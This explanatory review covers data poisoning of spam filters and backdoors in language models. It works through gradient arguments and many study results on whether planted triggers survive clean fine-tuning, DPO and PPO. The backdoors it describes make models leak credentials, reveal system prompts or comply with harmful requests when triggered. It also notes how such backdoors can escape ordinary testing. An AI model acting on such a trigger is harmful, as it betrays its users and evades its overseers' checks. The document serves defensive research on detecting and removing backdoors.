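Shared filters also get corrections from more people, so an honest majority could outvote an attacker with one account. Spammers have responded by using many accounts. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a spammer over messages that fake webmail accounts had marked as "not spam". Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using bots to vote from hijacked accounts. The false votes let spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. Their detection method identified 1.1 million suspect accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

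Honest users usually limit this kind of poison by reporting the spam that gets through. The attacker's accounts can undo this correction by voting that the spam is legitimate, and they can do so for every new batch. Four large campaigns against Gmail within a few months suggest that spammers repeat the attempt. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, did not report whether any campaign succeeded or how long its effects lasted, so the campaigns are not evidence of lasting damage.

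He recommends that operators limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or give less weight to each further report from the same user. Both measures reduce v, the attacker's share of the data in Kloft and Laskov's formula. With a cap, the attacker needs more accounts to reach the same share, though the webmail study shows that some attackers have a great many.

Bursztein also advises operators to run each newly trained filter alongside the previous one on the same traffic, and to release it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. These checks can stop a poisoned update before it reaches users, but they are more likely to catch a broad change than one aimed at a single supplier, whose emails may not be in the test set. The comparison can miss slow drift if each version differs only slightly from the one before. The fixed test set is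 better suited to detecting it because the set's labels do not change with the filter.

### Do neural filters forget in the same way?

By 2018 Gmail's filter also included a deep neural network, according to Bursztein. A neural filter has no word counts to subtract a message from. Whether a training window still removes old poison depends on which weights each round of training starts from.

If the operator starts each time from the same clean pretrained network and trains it only on mail from the window, a poisoned message that has left the window has no direct influence on the new filter, just as in SpamBayes. If the operator instead continues from last week's weights, the message has already changed those weights, and removing it from the training data does not undo the change. Poison in the pretrained network is outside the window, so every new version of the filter would start with it.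 And if the labels come from the filter's own verdicts, the loop from the supplier example can continue even after a fresh start, because the new data contains the poisoned labels.

Recent work on industrial detectors suggests that poison damages some kinds of model more than others. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on data from the Singapore water plant. They added readings from recorded attacks to the training data as if they were normal, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data. Detectors that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours, or by how many similar readings surround it, suffered most. Several simpler statistical methods remained fairly stable, and the two neural networks fell in between. A detector's accuracy after clean training did not predict how well it would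 withstand the poison.

These results do not support a general claim that neural detectors are easier to poison than older ones. They also provide little evidence about forgetting, because Ozbek and colleagues studied detectors trained offline and did not follow them through later updates. Their networks learned from sensor readings, so the results apply only loosely to a mail filter built on a network pretrained on text.

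An operator could test whether poison washes out of a filter by training two copies, one with a batch of poisoned mail in its training window and one without. Both would then train on the same later mail, with labels that come from neither copy. If the copies still classify mail differently after the batch has left the window, and the difference is larger than chance variation between training runs would explain, the poison is still affecting the filter.

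## Why can a backdoor in a language model outlast later training?

A backdoor can outlast later training because that training starts from the poisoned weights and corrects only errors on its own data. If the data never contains the trigger, the planted behaviour causes no errors, so the training doesn't directly correct it. The backdoor may still fade, because clean training changes weights that the planted behaviour also uses.

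### A spam filter with a trigger weight

Language models, like many much smaller models, learn by gradient descent. A number called the loss measures how wrong the model is on a batch of examples. For each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then changes the weight by the gradient times a small number called the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss for a batch has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't change.

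Suppose a spam filter uses logistic regression instead of word counts. It adds up the weights of the features present in a message to get a score z, then estimates the probability that the message is spam as p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). One feature, t, has weight v and is 1 if the message contains a certain trigger phrase and 0 otherwise. If y is the correct label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to v is (p − y)·t.

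An attacker has poisoned this filter so that v is −8. A typical spam message scores 4 without the phrase, which gives a spam probability of 0.98. With the phrase it scores −4, which gives a probability of 0.02. The operator then continues training on clean mail, none of which contains the phrase. Since t is 0 in every message, the loss gradient with respect to v is exactly zero, and v stays at −8 however long the training runs.

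The backdoor's effect can change somewhat even if the phrase's weight doesn't, because the score also depends on the other words. If clean training raised a typical spam message's score from 4 to 9, the phrase would lower it only to 1, and the filter would still rate the message as more likely spam than not. But nothing in the clean mail pushes the filter towards that result.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, a common training algorithm, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.999999, so the trigger weight would take about 693,000 steps (ln 2 / 0.000001) to halve. If clean training kept the other weights in place, a typical spam message containing the phrase would then score 0, and the filter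 would give it a 50% chance of being spam.

Suppose the operator instead sets all the weights to zero and trains on the same clean mail. The trigger weight starts at zero and its gradient is always zero, so the filter never acquires the backdoor. Both filters have the same design and finish training on the same data, but they differ because one started from poisoned weights. This happens even in a model small enough to retrain in seconds.

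### Training ends near where it started

The trigger weight is a special case of a more general result. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and learns from one dataset after another. The model has more weights than each dataset can determine, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the new data perfectly. Gradient descent, run until it converges, ends at the setting closest to the old weights. This is the w that minimizes ‖w − w_old‖ subject to Xw = y, where X contains the new inputs and y the correct answers. Training therefore leaves the weights unchanged in every direction that does not affect the answers on the new data.

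Researchers usually study this process to help a model keep its earlier skills while it learns new ones, but the same mathematics applies when the earlier skill is a backdoor.

A similar rule holds for classifiers. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) show that weakly regularised training on a sequence of tasks amounts to a series of projections. At each task, the weights move to the nearest point where they classify every new example correctly by a set margin (*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, 2025). So if the poisoned weights already do this, they don't move. A well-made backdoor leaves performance on clean examples intact, so training on clean data of a familiar kind may have very little to correct.

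These proofs cover linear models, but there is some evidence of the same tendency in neural networks. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, a 2024 paper on defences, tracked both the clean loss and the backdoor loss while fine-tuning models poisoned by four kinds of attack. Plain fine-tuning often left the weights near their starting values, where the backdoor still worked. This happened even though the researchers used all the clean samples they had, so a shortage of clean data was not the cause. Moving the weights further from their starting values helped weaken the backdoors without reducing performance on clean data.

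A language model's size can also help a backdoor persist. The more weights a model has, the more of them a dataset of a given size leaves undetermined. A larger model also costs more to train from scratch, so developers usually start from existing weights, sometimes another company's. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*).

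### Shared weights

Language models contain something close to the trigger weight. Each token has a row of numbers in an input table, and the model uses that row only when the token appears in the text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models have barely trained on, notes that if the model has a separate output table, only weight decay changes a token's input row during a training step where the token doesn't appear.

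Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this in OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training data. They found 251 tokens whose input rows had shrunk almost to zero. None of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Nearly all of the rows had shrunk by the same factor, about 38 halvings, which matches what weight decay alone should produce over all of pretraining.

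Weight decay can erase an unused row if the learning rate is high enough and training lasts long enough. OLMoE's learning rate peaked at 0.0004, and its pretraining covered 5.13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is much shorter and uses a much lower learning rate. With the same decay of 0.1, a run of 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 would shrink an unused row by only 1.5%.

A backdoor depends on more than one unused row, though. Souly and colleagues used three Latin-looking words as one of their triggers, and a model probably splits such words into tokens that also occur in ordinary text. The planted response also depends on weights in later layers, which the model uses for everything it reads. If the model uses a single table for input and output, training can change even the row of a token that never appears. This is because the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary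 at each step, so training adjusts every row of the output table. Liu and colleagues surveyed 101 models with a shared table and found none with a near-zero row for a token that text could produce, compared with 67 of 190 models with separate tables.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how sharing weights changes the outcome. The score is a for ordinary inputs and 0.6a + 0.8b for inputs with the trigger. A positive score produces the normal response, and a negative score produces the planted one. Poisoning has left a at 1 and b at −2, so ordinary inputs score 1, which is correct for the current task, and triggered inputs score −1.

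More clean training on the same task changes nothing, because ordinary inputs already have the right score. Suppose the developer now trains the model on a new task, in which ordinary inputs should score 2. Training raises a to 2 and leaves b unchanged, so triggered inputs score −0.4. The backdoor is weaker but still works. If the new task required a score of 0.5 instead, triggered inputs would score −1.3, and clean training would have accidentally strengthened the backdoor. A model trained from zero to give ordinary inputs a score of 2 would have a at 2 and b at 0, and triggered inputs would get a normal score of 1.2.

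Real fine-tuning mostly weakens backdoors. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, attribute this to updates based only on clean data, which dilute or overwrite the link between trigger and response. New subject matter can also change the internal representations that the link depends on.

### Initial strength and opposing gradients

Zhan and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula. They studied language models acting as software-engineering agents, with a backdoor that made the agent send a credentials file to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of agents solving programming tasks.

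Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, the average negative log probability of the planted response when the trigger is present. A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. Let G_bd be the gradient of that loss and G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data, each a list with one number per weight. A step of clean training at learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηG_cl. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss afterwards is

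L_bd(θ − ηG_cl) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η(G_bd · G_cl)

The product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor when the product is negative, and strengthens the backdoor when the product is positive. In the logistic filter, the clean gradient is zero at the trigger weight, so that weight adds nothing to the product. In the toy model with two weights, the product is negative when the new task raises a and positive when the task lowers a.

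The formula suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on two factors. The first is its initial strength, which Zhan and colleagues measure as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. The second is how far clean gradients support or oppose the backdoor, which they call compatibility and calculate by dividing the product by the length of G_bd.

They measured both in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, just after planting an ordinary backdoor. Compatibility was negative in all three, at −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, so clean training pushed against the backdoor even though the clean data did not contain the trigger. This is likely because a clean example and a triggered one are nearly identical apart from the comment. Training an agent to issue the normal command in one context also makes that command more probable in the other.

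Initial strength was between 9.5 and 10.9, which corresponds to a backdoor loss below 0.0001, so the planted response was almost certain. If clean training raised the loss from 0.00005 to 0.1, a two-thousandfold increase, the response would still have a probability of about 90%. A tester who counts how often it appears would see almost no change over most of that rise.

To test the two factors, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that differed in strength and compatibility, and gave each at least two runs of the same clean fine-tuning. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, while the strongest had rates of up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the rate generally rose with compatibility.

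These comparisons support the view that both factors matter, but they don't show how much each contributes, because the variants in a group were only approximately equal in the factor meant to stay fixed. The researchers also calculated compatibility from the same clean data they then used for fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a developer could predict survival under different data. Some tasks appeared in more than one of the datasets for planting, fine-tuning and testing. When the researchers kept the tasks separate in another experiment, an ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model survived half as often, which suggests that the success rates in the comparisons are too high for cases without overlap.

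The formula describes one small step from the starting weights. Over thousands of steps, both gradients change, and the approximation can fail. In one test by Cui and colleagues, the clean and backdoor gradients were slightly aligned, with a similarity of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet clean fine-tuning still reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. They measured gradients at the model's last layer instead of across all its weights, so this result does not directly contradict the formula, but it does show that a positive similarity at the start does not guarantee that the backdoor will survive.

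The formula also does not explain why reinforcement learning changed attack success very little in Zhan and colleagues' main tests. Part of the reason may be that the weights hardly moved. Supervised fine-tuning took 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, while reinforcement learning took 150 steps at no more than 0.0000005. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure the reinforcement learning stage was at least 2,000 times smaller. The reward also depends on what the agent does, so if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, nothing prompts the agent to carry out the planted action and training cannot penalise it.

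### Why more clean data may not dilute a backdoor

In their pretraining experiment with the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues tested whether enough clean data can cancel the effect of a few poisoned documents in the same training run. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

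The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse, and the poisoned models ended above 200. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, once the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

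Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution by clean text. This is at most part of the explanation, because the amount of clean text also made little difference among models of the same size. In another experiment, they continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

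A backdoor in a language model may outlast later training because little of that training involves the trigger. In the logistic filter, only messages with the trigger phrase change the trigger weight, so a given number of poisoned messages moves it about as far whether a hundred or a million clean messages come in between. In a language model, clean text can also affect the response to the trigger, but when the text has little to do with the trigger, adding more of it should have only a small effect.

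The same thing can happen in a filter that counts words, because clean mail dilutes a poisoned word only if the word appears in it. In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised a supplier's name to a raw score of 0.95 in a window of 10,000 messages. In a window 20 times as large, with the same mix of clean mail, the name would occur in 100 legitimate messages, and the same attack would raise its score only to about 0.50. But if the attack messages contained a phrase that no other mail contains, the phrase would have a raw score of 1 and a smoothed score of 0.995 in either window.

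*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study that includes logistic regression, concludes that poison shifts a classifier most easily along directions in which clean data varies little, because the clean examples provide little signal to counteract it. The trigger phrase is the extreme case because no clean message contains it.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then fitted a formula to the attack success rate in terms of the dataset's size n and the number of poisoned examples β:

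attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the results about as well, so this one is best read as a summary of the range they tested and may not hold for much larger datasets.

The effect of poisoned examples also depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. In the Pythia experiments, packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples,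 and leave this for others to test.

The order of the data also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when it was spread through the whole training run and mostly failed when it was concentrated at the beginning. Later clean data evidently changed weights that the backdoor relied on, whereas in the logistic filter, later clean messages never change the trigger weight.

Poison that degrades a model's overall performance behaves differently from a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that poisoned pretraining text raised a model's perplexity on clean text, approximately following a power law in the share of poisoned text, so the proportion matters for this kind of damage. The damage affects how the model handles ordinary text, and training on any clean document works against it.

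The near-constant number of documents needed to plant a backdoor does not show how long the backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues measured their 72 models before any post-training.

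## What happens to backdoors when models are trained further?

After further training on clean data, published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%. Most backdoors weaken, some no longer show up in tests, and a few that researchers designed to last hardly weaken. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on what happens to backdoors in realistic post-training inconclusive.

### Poison in the pretraining data

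In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues report what they call the first test of whether poison in pretraining data survives post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains them directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

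The researchers tested three backdoors, each in a separate model. The first trigger made the model write gibberish. The second made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions, and the third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. A fourth kind of poison had no trigger and taught models to favour one product over another or to treat false claims as true, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

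The gibberish backdoor survived best. After both stages of post-training, the trigger produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, while prompts without it got no more gibberish than an unpoisoned model would give. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in models with more than a billion weights it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did from clean models. The false beliefs and product preferences survived too and could affect anyone who asked about those subjects.

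The harmful-request backdoor did not survive as intended. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean ones. But the trigger still changed their behaviour, often making them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full pattern, because the models had been trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for their type.

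Another possible reason is that a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway, as Souly and colleagues point out. The poison therefore taught the models to respond to the trigger roughly as they would have responded without it, and later safety training could teach them to refuse in both cases. Gibberish differs from ordinary text from the start, so models poisoned to produce it had to learn a separate response to the trigger.

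Zhang and colleagues counted poison as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, compared with a clean model. For most of the attacks, they had no success rates from before post-training, so they could not tell how much of the effect post-training had removed.

They also tested smaller doses of the gibberish poison. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the training data, about a million tokens, but did not clearly survive at 0.0001%. Each poisoned chat contained a reply of only 256 random bytes, so the larger dose was probably several thousand documents and the smaller one a few hundred. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used are closer to the smaller dose, though the comparison is rough because their documents were several times longer and went into different models.

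Souly and colleagues measured how quickly more pretraining erodes a different backdoor. They trained Pythia to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, using three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, until the trigger worked almost every time. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Attack success fell slowly, and by different amounts in the three runs. In one run it fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so anyone judging by early results would have been wrong about which backdoor would last longer. The researchers do not draw a general rule from three runs.

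In another test, they added five batches of poison near the end of Pythia's pretraining and completed the remaining 995 steps on clean text. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would weaken the backdoor only about as much as going from 10 to 100. The learning rate was close to its lowest by then, which probably slowed the decline.

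The clean steps also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon almost eliminated these false activations, although the real trigger still worked to some extent. Someone testing the model without knowing the trigger would then be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

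Fine-tuning against the planted response worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches harmless answers to harmful requests. After 250 steps on 2,000 examples, the attack success rate was almost zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 other examples.

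### Poison in the fine-tuning data

The same treatment removed the German backdoor less completely when Souly and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5-turbo. They had planted the backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30%, but further examples did not bring it to zero.

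They also tested clean training unrelated to the planted behaviour. They planted their harmful-request backdoor in Llama, then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

This much fine-tuning may make the model worse at other tasks. In a separate check, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on just 1,000 examples without poison, and its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop occurred because the model often explained its answer instead of giving the letter of an option. The clean data was narrow, and training on it probably changed much more than the backdoor.

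Cui and colleagues compared backdoors built in different ways, in three small models with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion weights. The normal task was to label a text's sentiment as positive or negative, and the trigger made the model reply that it could not answer. After planting each backdoor, they fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. They then trained the models on mathematics and programming, mixing in some clean sentiment examples to preserve performance on the original task.

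With a fixed trigger made of rare words, the attack success rate started at 100% in the smallest model, 87% in the middle one and 46% in the largest. Clean training on the sentiment task lowered these rates to 70%, 4% and 0%, respectively. Training on the other subjects left the rate at 2% in the middle model and 0% in the largest.

A second trigger, which the researchers chose so that the models would learn the planted response easily, initially succeeded 100% of the time in all three models. Clean sentiment training reduced its success rate to 91%, 77% and 4%, from the smallest model to the largest. After the mathematics and programming training, the rates were 15%, 29% and 17%, so attack success in the largest model rose from 4% to 17% without any new poison.

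The third trigger was designed so that clean training on the sentiment task would reinforce the backdoor instead of removing it. Its success rate was 100% in every model before and after the clean sentiment training, and 99% or 100% after the later training on other subjects. Reversing the order of the two rounds made almost no difference in the largest model, where the success rate was 99% after the first round and 98% after the second.

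This backdoor weakened only when the researchers left the clean sentiment examples out of the second round. In the largest model, attack success then fell to 67%, and sentiment accuracy was 81%, compared with 88% when the examples were included. Including the examples preserved both the model's skill and the backdoor. Keeping some of the weights fixed during fine-tuning had a similar effect. Attack success stayed at 100% and sentiment accuracy was 95%, but the model scored only 10% on programming, compared with 46% under ordinary fine-tuning.

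In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Once a prompt passed a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. They planted this behaviour during fine-tuning on programming tasks, and it worked in 100% of tests when the prompt was a few tokens over the limit. When they then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%.

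Unlike a rare phrase, a length trigger can appear in ordinary data by chance. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of this by mixing clean examples of the triggering length into the poisoned training data of a related backdoor. When the trigger was one exact length, attack success was 97% with 20 clean examples and 78% with 100. When any length above a limit triggered the backdoor, attack success was still 95% with 100 clean examples. They did not report how many news articles in the later fine-tuning were long enough to trigger the original backdoor, so the fall to 40% may be partly due to clean examples of the trigger.

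Even these reduced rates could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts succeed independently, a backdoor that works 15% of the time has an 80% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and one that works 40% of the time has a more than 99% chance.

### Clean preference training

According to Souly and colleagues, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning can persist through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and models with hidden reasoning.

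Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase followed the request. They planted it during supervised fine-tuning by altering some of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse. Altering 90 of them (2%) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

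They then gave the models preference training with either DPO or PPO, using a public dataset of human judgements about answers to harmful requests. PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which a separate reward model, trained on the preferences, scores the main model's answers. When the preference data was clean, both methods brought attack success close to zero in all four models. In the smallest model, DPO did so even after the researchers had altered 180 of the refusal examples.

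### Is the backdoor gone or only inactive?

Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor but does not eliminate it. They base this on runs in which they also poisoned the preference data. In the smallest model, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs, and 92.8% of the time when they poisoned 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. Both add up to 1.5%, but the refusal examples and preference pairs are separate datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may differ.

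The difference was greater with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but it largely worked on the larger models when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Even this combination failed on the smallest model.

These runs show that early poison can make later poison more effective. The models never received clean preference training, so the runs don't show whether a backdoor would survive it. The poisoned preference data came directly after the poisoned fine-tuning, while the backdoor still worked.

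To test whether clean training fully removes a backdoor, researchers could train a poisoned model on clean data until attack success is near zero, and then add a little new poison. They would give a never-poisoned model the same clean training and the same new poison. If the first model acquired the backdoor more easily, some part of the old backdoor must have remained.

The second model matters because clean training can affect how easily a model learns a backdoor. In one test by Souly and colleagues, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning but not after clean fine-tuning, a difference they could not explain.

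Sanderson and colleagues report one run in which they added new poison after a clean stage, and the result counts against their claim. They gave a Llama model poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. Poisoning the reward model did not reactivate the backdoor, although it had in larger models that went straight from poisoned fine-tuning to PPO. The researchers describe the clean DPO stage as a filter.

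This is still weak evidence that the backdoor was gone. The run covers one model, and its results are harmfulness scores for the model's answers rather than attack success rates. Poisoning the reward model is also a weak attack on its own, and poisoned DPO might have brought the backdoor back.

In another experiment, Sanderson and colleagues used one trigger in the fine-tuning data and a different one in the DPO data. After both stages, Llama's answers to harmful requests had an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first trigger and −5.23 with the second, where a lower score means a more harmful answer. The first trigger therefore still had a small effect after DPO, even though it never appeared in the DPO data. But that data was also poisoned, and the model may have partly generalised from the second trigger to the first.

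In Cui and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 4% to 17%. This is better evidence that a backdoor can remain when tests barely detect it, because all the later training was clean. However, the result comes from one model and one trigger, and the success rate had not quite fallen to zero before the increase.

### The results side by side

In the table, "before" means after the poisoning but before the later training. Rates separated by commas are for Cui and colleagues' three models, from smallest to largest.

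| Study and model | Stage of poisoning | Later clean training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.6 to 7 billion weights, gibberish | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Not measured | Up to 100% |
| Same models, harmful requests | Pretraining | Same | Not measured | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia, 6.9 billion | Pretraining | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | About 100% | Slow, uneven decline |
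| Same model | Pretraining | 2,000 German questions answered in English | High | Almost 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | At least 100 German questions answered in English | Above 80% | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless instructions | Varied with the number of poisoned examples | Almost 0% |
| Cui and colleagues, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion, rare-word trigger | Fine-tuning | Same task | 100%, 87%, 46% | 70%, 4%, 0% |
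| Same models, trigger chosen to be easy to learn | Fine-tuning | Same task | 100% in all | 91%, 77%, 4% |
| Same models and trigger | Fine-tuning | Other subjects after that, with some of the old data | 91%, 77%, 4% | 15%, 29%, 17% |
| Same models, trigger designed to last | Fine-tuning | Same task, then other subjects with some of the old data | 100% in all | 99%, 100%, 100% |
| Same trigger, 1.5 billion | Fine-tuning | Same task, then other subjects without the old data | 100% | 67% |
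| Wen and colleagues, length trigger | Fine-tuning | Sorting news articles | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 1.7 to 8 billion | Fine-tuning | DPO or PPO on harmful requests | Above 90% with 2% poison | Almost 0% |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because only some of them used later training that covered the requests the backdoor affects. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that affected harmful requests, then trained on preferences about harmful requests, so the training kept rewarding safe answers where the trigger was meant to produce unsafe ones. Souly and colleagues did much the same when they trained Pythia to answer German questions in English. Wen and colleagues instead used news articles, which gave the model no practice in protecting its system prompt, and 40% of the attack's success remained.

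Whether further training covers the affected requests does not fully explain which backdoors survive. Llama lost its harmful-request backdoor after training on harmless instructions alone, though it took 100,000 of them. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived training on ordinary questions with sensible answers, even though it affected every kind of request and all of that training was therefore relevant. Clean examples of the affected task even protected the backdoor when it used the trigger that Cui and colleagues designed to last. Relevant clean data can therefore weaken or preserve a backdoor, depending on how the attacker built it.

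The studies used very different amounts of poison. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues put about 100 million poisoned tokens into pretraining, while Sanderson and colleagues altered between about 20 and 180 fine-tuning examples. The larger dose may be one reason the gibberish lasted, and the tests with smaller doses support this. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, adding more poison made little difference. DPO removed the effect of both 20 and 180 altered examples, and the harmless instructions did the same in Llama at every dose Souly and colleagues tried. These doses may all have been too small to reveal an effect on persistence.

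The stage at which the poison enters also determines how much clean training can follow. Poison from pretraining normally has to survive all of post-training, while poison from the last stage before release is followed by no further training until the next update. Sanderson and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during DPO was still visible after PPO, but they had poisoned the PPO stage as well, so the result is little evidence of how the backdoor would fare under clean training. None of these experiments planted the same backdoor at different stages and then gave every model the same clean training, so they cannot separate the effect of the stage from the effect of the dose.

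The type of later training does not alone determine whether a backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues gave all their poisoned models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and afterwards the gibberish backdoor still worked but the harmful-request backdoor did not. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, DPO and PPO both reduced attack success almost to zero, although the two methods work quite differently. Both used the same preferences about harmful requests, so both acted on the behaviour that the backdoor changed.

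The evidence on model size is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. Cui and colleagues tested three small models and found that the ordinary rare-word backdoor persisted most in the smallest. However, it was also strongest in that model to begin with, and the three models came from two families. Apart from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published, every model in the table has 8 billion weights or fewer, so the same rates may not apply to much larger commercial models.

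Ordinary test scores do not show a backdoor's survival rate either. After Wen and colleagues retrained a poisoned model on news articles, it classified 91.55% of them correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never been poisoned. The retrained model still revealed its system prompt in about 40% of triggered tests.

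## How can a harmful update be traced to its source?

Operators have to find poisoned examples to delete them, and they have to identify the harmful update to know how far to roll back. A spam filter is small enough that operators can test each message by training the filter with and without it. For a large language model this would take millions of training runs, so developers use data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. They can also test saved versions of the model to find when the behaviour began.

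### Testing one message at a time

Nelson and colleagues call their test for SpamBayes "reject on negative impact". To judge a message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail. They trained the filter on the 20 messages, then on the same 20 plus the message being judged, and compared how many validation messages each version misclassified. They averaged the difference over five draws. If a message makes the filter clearly worse, the operator leaves it out of training.

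Nelson and colleagues tested this method on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions each. Training on an attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of about 25 in each validation set. For ordinary spam, the reduction was at most 4.4. Using a threshold between these two numbers identified every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam, though the researchers describe the experiments as preliminary.

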